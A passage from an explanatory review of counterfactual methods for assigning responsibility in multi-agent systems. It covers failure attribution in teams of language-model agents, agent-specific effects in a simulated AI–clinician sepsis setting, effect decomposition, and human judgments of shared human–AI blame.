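That comparison overstates the new method's advantage, because an exhaustive search can reach the right scores long before it finishes. When an exhaustive search used the same tree, the new method's advantage in reaching the right scores was often much smaller. It needed at least 30% fewer steps in several settings and almost five times fewer in one. For the longest games, the exact scores are unknown, so the method could be checked only against lower bounds. It reached those bounds in every run except in 13-card Goofspiel, where it reached them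 in 96% of runs.

The 2023 paper also goes back to the Chockler–Halpern formula and counts an agent's own contingency actions in k. The determined assassin would again score 1/2.

When the noise is unknown, the method draws ten sets of noise values that fit the run, searches each one and averages the scores. In the largest games that the authors could check exactly, the error was at most 0.25 in more than 75% of runs, which is still large on a scale from 0 to 1. More computing power would not necessarily reduce it, because the recorded run may contain too little information about the noise.

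### Failures in teams of language-model agents

Since 2025, researchers have studied a similar problem in teams of AI agents that use large language models to plan, search the web or write code. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Who&When benchmark of 184 annotated failures from 127 such teams. The task is to name the agent and the step responsible for each failure.

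Zhang and colleagues define a decisive error as a mistake whose correction would turn failure into success, and they select the earliest one. This is a but-for test on single actions, so it misses failures that only a combination of changes could have prevented. It also ignores how the other agents would have reacted, which is the issue in the poisoning examples. The definition assumes that later actions are "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness", rather than produced by replaying the agents' policies. Taken literally, this makes the test too easy to pass, because if every later step is correct, fixing almost any early mistake will make the run succeed, even a mistake from which the agents recovered.

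The benchmark's answers come from three experts, who spent about 84 hours reading the records and were each unsure of 15% to 30% of their annotations. The best automated methods identified the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the right step in 14.2%.

Accuracy has since improved. In *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026) found the right step in 33% of failures from a hand-built team and 50% of those from automatically generated teams. They used GPT-4o, which is an old model, but three newer open models did worse with the same method. Liao and colleagues keep the 2025 definition and ask a language model to judge whether a correction would have worked, without running the correction. The judge in *Who Broke the System?* (2026) does the same. High accuracy on the benchmark therefore means agreement with the experts,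 which is weaker evidence than a successful replay.

Other researchers have changed the definition. In *DCFA* (2026), if no single correction would rescue the run, the decisive error is the one whose correction would reduce the failure most. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) looks for the earliest point at which failure becomes inevitable. If one agent invents a fact and a second agent, whose job is to check facts, misses it, it attributes the failure to the checker. Under the 2022 definition, both actions would be causes if correcting either one would have rescued the run, and each agent would have a Chockler–Halpern score of 1. Because the 2022 definition allows several causes, a benchmark that accepts only one answer cannot test it.

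In *Causal Agent Replay*, Shah (2026) does rerun the agents. Shah treats a run as a structural causal model, resamples one step and lets the agent continue with fresh randomness. Because this also resamples every later decision, a harmless early step can seem to matter. Shah therefore selects the latest step at which a new choice would still change the outcome.

In *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, Mahale (2026) compared this rule with replays that reuse the original noise, as the 2022 definition requires. The test used a simple artificial chain in which one step retrieves information and a later step acts on it. Shah's rule selected the later step in all 60 runs, but in 52 of them the retrieval step had the largest effect when the original noise was reused.

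Reusing noise is difficult with language models, which generate one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Mahale shows that if a changed context shifts 18% of the probability to other tokens, no way of sharing noise can give the same token more than 82% of the time. At that rate, ten tokens in a row would match about 14% of the time.

The 2022 definition's use of information states also causes a problem with language-model agents, which often read the whole conversation so far. Replacing one early message changes the information state of every agent that reads it. Nearly all the later actions in a but-for cause would then become contingencies, and responsibility would shift towards whoever acted first. An investigator could avoid this by using a less detailed information state, but would have to justify what it leaves out.

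*CausalLoss-Fin* (Sharma, 2026) searches for the smallest set of changes that would have prevented a loss, which is closer to the 2022 approach. Sharma tested this on simulated payment systems in which messages can arrive late or not at all, and the agents were fixed programs rather than language models. In 70 of the 545 cases, either of two faults was enough to cause the loss. Repairing one fault at a time identified none of these causes, while searching for sets identified all of them.

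Sharma also found that a method limited to the agent's actions attributed every infrastructure failure to the agent, and that correcting the action it identified recovered none of the money. The 2022 definition also allows only agents' actions to be causes. If a message got lost and the agent could have avoided the financial loss by acting differently, the definition would count the agent's action as a cause but not the lost message.

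## How much of an action's effect passes through other agents

Suppose two patients with sepsis each died after the AI recommended treatment C and the clinician accepted it. Each would certainly have lived if the AI had recommended treatment E. In the cure case, this is because E works and the clinician never overrides the AI. In the override case, E is as useless as C, but the clinician distrusts E and would have replaced it with a treatment that works.

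The total counterfactual effect of an alternative action is how much it would have changed the probability of an outcome in that particular run. In both cases, recommending E would have raised the probability of survival from 0 to 1, so its total effect is 1. Triantafyllou and colleagues (2024) distinguish the cases by measuring how much of the effect passes through the clinician. This clinician-specific effect is 0 in the cure case and 1 in the override case.

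### Three worlds

The general measure, called the counterfactual agent-specific effect, covers any chosen group of agents and combines three versions of the same run, all with the same noise:

1. In world 1, the alternative action replaces the actual one, and everyone responds to it.
2. World 2 is the actual run.
3. In world 3, the actual action stays in place. The chosen agents take the later actions they took in world 1, and all other agents take their later actions from world 2. The states follow from these actions.

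For an outcome y and an actual run τ, the effect is

P(y in world 3 | τ) − P(y | τ)

The last term is 1 if y occurred in the actual run and 0 if it did not. With the clinician as the chosen agent and survival as y, the two cases work out as follows:

| World | AI recommends | Cure case | Override case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | E | clinician accepts; patient lives | clinician overrides; patient lives |
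| 2 | C | clinician accepts; patient dies | clinician accepts; patient dies |
| 3 | C | clinician accepts; patient dies | clinician overrides; patient lives |

The clinician-specific effect of 0 in the cure case depends on how acceptance is modeled. In the paper's model, a clinician who accepts a recommendation takes no action, so in world 3 the patient receives C. If acceptance in world 1 were modeled as the action "give E", the clinician would give E in world 3 too, the patient would live, and the effect would be 1. Both models fit the same events, so an investigator has to decide in advance whether approving a treatment counts as choosing it.

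### Why two worlds are not enough

Judea Pearl had already described a tool for tracing effects, the path-specific effect, in 2001. It uses a diagram with an arrow from each cause to whatever it directly influences. The investigator blocks some arrows, so that they transmit only the influence of the original action, and measures the effect of changing the action through the remaining arrows. To isolate the clinician's part, the investigator could block the arrow from the AI's treatment to the patient and keep the AI's later recommendations as they were.

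This fails for a clinician who ignores the recommendations and looks only at the patient's state, such as one who takes over whenever the patient's blood pressure is critical. E would have lowered the blood pressure, and the clinician would have responded with a drug that saves the patient. With the arrow from treatment to patient closed, the blood pressure never changes, so the clinician never reacts and the path-specific effect is 0. Reopening the arrow lets E help the patient directly, so the measure can be positive even for a clinician who never overrides anything.

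A path-specific effect combines only two worlds, one for the open arrows and one for the closed ones. World 3 combines the clinician's actions from a run in which E influences everything, the AI's actions from the actual run, and patient states that may match neither run. Triantafyllou and colleagues therefore define a broader path-specific effect that has an additional set of closed arrows and can express both measures.

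In world 3 of the blood-pressure example, the clinician gives the drug to a patient who received C and whose blood pressure may be normal. If it is normal and the drug helps only when blood pressure is low, the patient dies and the clinician-specific effect is 0, even though the clinician's reaction would have saved the patient's life under E.

### Ranking the possible outcomes

Like other counterfactuals, an agent-specific effect cannot be determined from records alone. Neither can the average version of the measure, which does not refer to a particular run. Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that even experiments cannot determine that average when the outcome lies more than one step after the action.

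Their solution is to assume noise monotonicity, under which higher noise never moves a result down its ranking. Every state and action variable needs such a ranking. Suppose that the possible conditions of a patient the next day have these probabilities:

| Treatment | Low blood pressure | Low oxygen | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| E | 20% | 30% | 50% |

The conditions lie along a noise scale from 0 to 1 in the order of the columns, each taking up a length equal to its probability. If a patient on C had low blood pressure, the noise was between 0 and 0.5. Within that range, E leads to low blood pressure from 0 to 0.2 and low oxygen from 0.2 to 0.5. Under E, the patient would therefore have had a 40% chance of low blood pressure, a 60% chance of low oxygen and no chance of being stable.

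Other rankings can give other answers for the same patient:

| Ranking, lowest to highest | Low blood pressure under E | Low oxygen under E | Stable under E |
|---|---|---|---|
| low blood pressure, low oxygen, stable | 40% | 60% | 0% |
| low oxygen, low blood pressure, stable | 40% | 0% | 60% |
| stable, low oxygen, low blood pressure | 40% | 60% | 0% |

There is no obvious medical reason to rank low oxygen above or below low blood pressure, but the ranking determines whether E had a 60% chance of making this patient stable or no chance at all. Nor is there a way to choose the ranking from the records, because Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that a noise-monotonic model exists for any MMDP and any ranking.

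*Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2025) instead reports a range, from the lowest to the highest answer across all causal models that satisfy two assumptions. The first is counterfactual stability. The second is that, under the alternative action, the observed outcome cannot become less likely and an outcome that could have occurred but did not cannot become more likely. In the example, these assumptions put the chance of being stable under E between 30% and 50%, which excludes both 0% and 60%. With no assumptions, the range would be 0% to 100%.

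*Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2026) also allows for errors in probabilities estimated from limited data. Both papers deal with a single decision maker. Ranges for agent-specific effects would also have to cover uncertainty about how the other agents would have acted, which would probably make the ranges wider.

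### Estimating the effect

Once the investigator has chosen the rankings, the calculation is simple:

1. Draw noise values that fit the actual run.
2. Replay the run with the alternative action, and record what the chosen agents do afterwards.
3. Replay it again with the original action, forcing the chosen agents to repeat the actions from step 2 and the other agents to repeat their actual ones. Record the outcome.
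4. Repeat with new noise values, find the share of repetitions that end in the outcome of interest, and subtract 1 if that outcome occurred in the actual run.

If the rankings are correct, the estimates are right on average. Triantafyllou and colleagues tested what happens when the rankings are wrong, using a new version of the Graph simulation in which the correct model is known. Six agents start at one point and have four moves to spread out equally over three end points. At most of the points, each agent moves randomly with a probability that ranges from 5% for agent 1 to 30% for agent 6, and otherwise follows a shared rule.

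The researchers generated 500 failed runs and looked for single actions that could have prevented the failure. They kept the 854 alternative actions with a total effect of at least 0.75 and measured how much of each effect passed through every group of the other five agents. The estimates remained fairly accurate when the researchers misjudged the probabilities of random moves by up to 5 percentage points, but wrong rankings of the three possible moves could cause large errors.

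Reversing the correct ranking caused only small errors, which the paper calls interesting. It should cause none apart from sampling error, because a reversed ranking only swaps high noise for low noise. This is why the top and bottom rows of the table above give the same answers. The six possible rankings of three moves therefore produce only three different models, while rankings of eight treatments could produce as many as 20,160.

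### The simulated clinician

The second experiment used the sepsis simulator, with a program in the role of the clinician. The possible treatments are eight combinations of antibiotics, vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) and mechanical ventilation. Triantafyllou and colleagues trained the AI as if antibiotics worked better, and vasopressors worse, than they do in the simulator, so that its recommendations could differ from the clinician's choices. A trust setting determines how readily the clinician accepts the AI's recommendations.

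For each trust level, the researchers took 100 runs in which the patient died. Across all levels, they found 9,197 alternative actions by the AI or the clinician with a total effect of at least 0.8, meaning that the action would very probably have saved the patient. Of the AI's actions in this set, close to 40% had a clinician-specific effect above 0.75 even at a trust level of 0.6, which the researchers describe as large. For those actions, most of the benefit would also have occurred if the AI had kept its original recommendation and the clinician had acted as if it had changed.

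The average clinician-specific effect fell as the clinician's trust in the AI rose, and reached zero at complete trust. The path-specific measure stayed above zero even then. This is a good reason to prefer the clinician-specific measure, but its zero follows from its definition, since a clinician who never overrides the AI acts the same way in every world.

The paper also suggests that the measure could reveal how much a clinician trusts an AI. That seems doubtful, because calculating it requires the clinician's policy, which already includes the rate of overrides.

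Nobody knows the correct rankings for the sepsis simulator, so the researchers repeated the analysis with five randomly chosen sets of rankings and found similar trends each time. This check offers only limited reassurance, because it compared averages over many actions, and the zero at full trust would appear under any ranking. An investigation of one death would need the estimate for that patient, which could still change a great deal with the rankings.

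### Splitting the whole effect

An agent-specific effect covers only part of what an action does. Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, divide the total effect into a part that passes through all later actions and a part that passes through changes in the state:

total effect = total agent-specific effect − reverse state-specific effect

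The total agent-specific effect uses a version of world 3 in which every agent later acts as it would have after the alternative action. The reverse state-specific effect is the change in the outcome from world 1 to this world 3, where the original action is restored but the agents still respond as they would to the alternative. With its sign reversed, it is the part of the action's effect that passes through the state.

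In the paper's main example, a simulated clinician accepts the AI's recommendation of antibiotics and ventilation at step 10, and the treatment later fails. Antibiotics and vasopressors would have had an 82% chance of success. Of these 82 percentage points, 37.4 (45.6% of the total) pass through the later actions of the clinician and the AI, and 44.6 (54.4%) pass through the patient's condition.

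The formula always holds, but it is not the only way to split the effect. Suppose that E would have cured a patient by itself and would also have led the clinician to add a drug the next day that was enough to cure the patient without E. The formula assigns the whole effect to the clinician's response, because the drug alone saves the patient in world 3. If we instead started by giving E and holding the clinician's actions as they were, the patient would also live, and the whole effect would pass through the state. The method does not average over these two orders, although it does average over orders when dividing the agents' part.

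They divide the total agent-specific effect among the agents with the Shapley value, using agent-specific effects in place of marginal inefficiencies. They need such a rule because the agents' separate effects rarely add up to the total. Across 8,728 alternative actions from 600 failed sepsis runs, the sum of the clinician-specific and AI-specific effects differed from the total agent-specific effect by as much as 95%. *COSAC* (2026), a method for training teams that act in sequence, also separates an agent's direct effect from its effect through later agents, but the split is clean only because the method assumes that the team's reward is a sum of separate contributions from each agent.

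Triantafyllou and colleagues suggest using the division to limit what an agent is held responsible for. In the 82% example, the clinician could perhaps have predicted how the patient would respond but not how an unfamiliar AI would. Leaving out the AI's part reduces the clinician's share of responsibility for the action to 73.5%. This implies that the AI's responses account for 26.5% of the effect and the clinician's own later responses for about 19%. The formula does not determine whether the clinician should have foreseen the AI's behaviour.

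Another experiment shows a problem with how the rule treats agents who direct others. A language model acted as planner, telling two programs which objects to collect and where to deliver them. The researchers changed one program's action so that it picked up a green object instead of a pink one. In response, the planner sent that program to a different destination. Yet the planner's share of the effect was zero, and the program that carried the object received all of the agents' part, because the planner can change the world only through the other agents and the calculation fixes their actions separately. By the same reasoning, any agent that only gives instructions will receive a share of zero, even if the others follow every instruction.

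The method uses a different rule to divide the part of the effect that passes through the state. Each state's share depends on how much uncertainty about this part would fall if the noise at that step, including noise in the agents' actions, were known. In the 82% example, almost all of this part goes to the patient's condition at step 13. That is where the replay is hardest to predict, but it may not be where the patient's fate changed. If the noise is fully known, there is no uncertainty to reduce, so the method does not divide this part among the states.

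### How people judge responsibility

The 2024 paper warns that people should check whether agent-specific effects agree with human intuitions and norms before using them. Tsirtsis, Gomez-Rodriguez and Gerstenberg (2024), in *Towards a computational model of responsibility judgments in sequential human-AI collaboration*, studied how people judge a human and an AI who act in sequence, but did not test this measure. Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez also worked at MPI-SWS.

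They showed 50 people 16 simulated car journeys in which a human and an AI shared the driving and arrived late for work. The human knew about road closures and the AI knew about traffic jams. At some point, the AI asked the human who should drive the rest of the way. The journeys formed eight pairs. Both journeys in a pair showed the same drive, but the opposite decision would have got the car there on time in only one of them. Participants rated the responsibility of the human and of the AI from 0 to 100.

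On average, participants rated the human about 6.5 points higher when the other decision would have worked. The 95% interval runs from −0.75 to 13.78, so the true difference could be zero. A model predicted the average ratings of the human well (correlation 0.83) by combining this counterfactual with how expected the other decision was. The best predictor of the ratings of the AI was how long it had driven (correlation 0.96), although these ratings varied little between journeys.

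Participants also differed from one another. Time at the wheel best predicted how 21 of the 50 rated the human, while the full model was the best predictor for only three. If this pattern extends to hospitals, many people may judge an AI by how much of the treatment it handled, which none of the counterfactual effects measures. A direct test would hold the total effect constant and vary how much of it passes through the clinician, as in the cure and override cases, then ask people how responsible the AI was.
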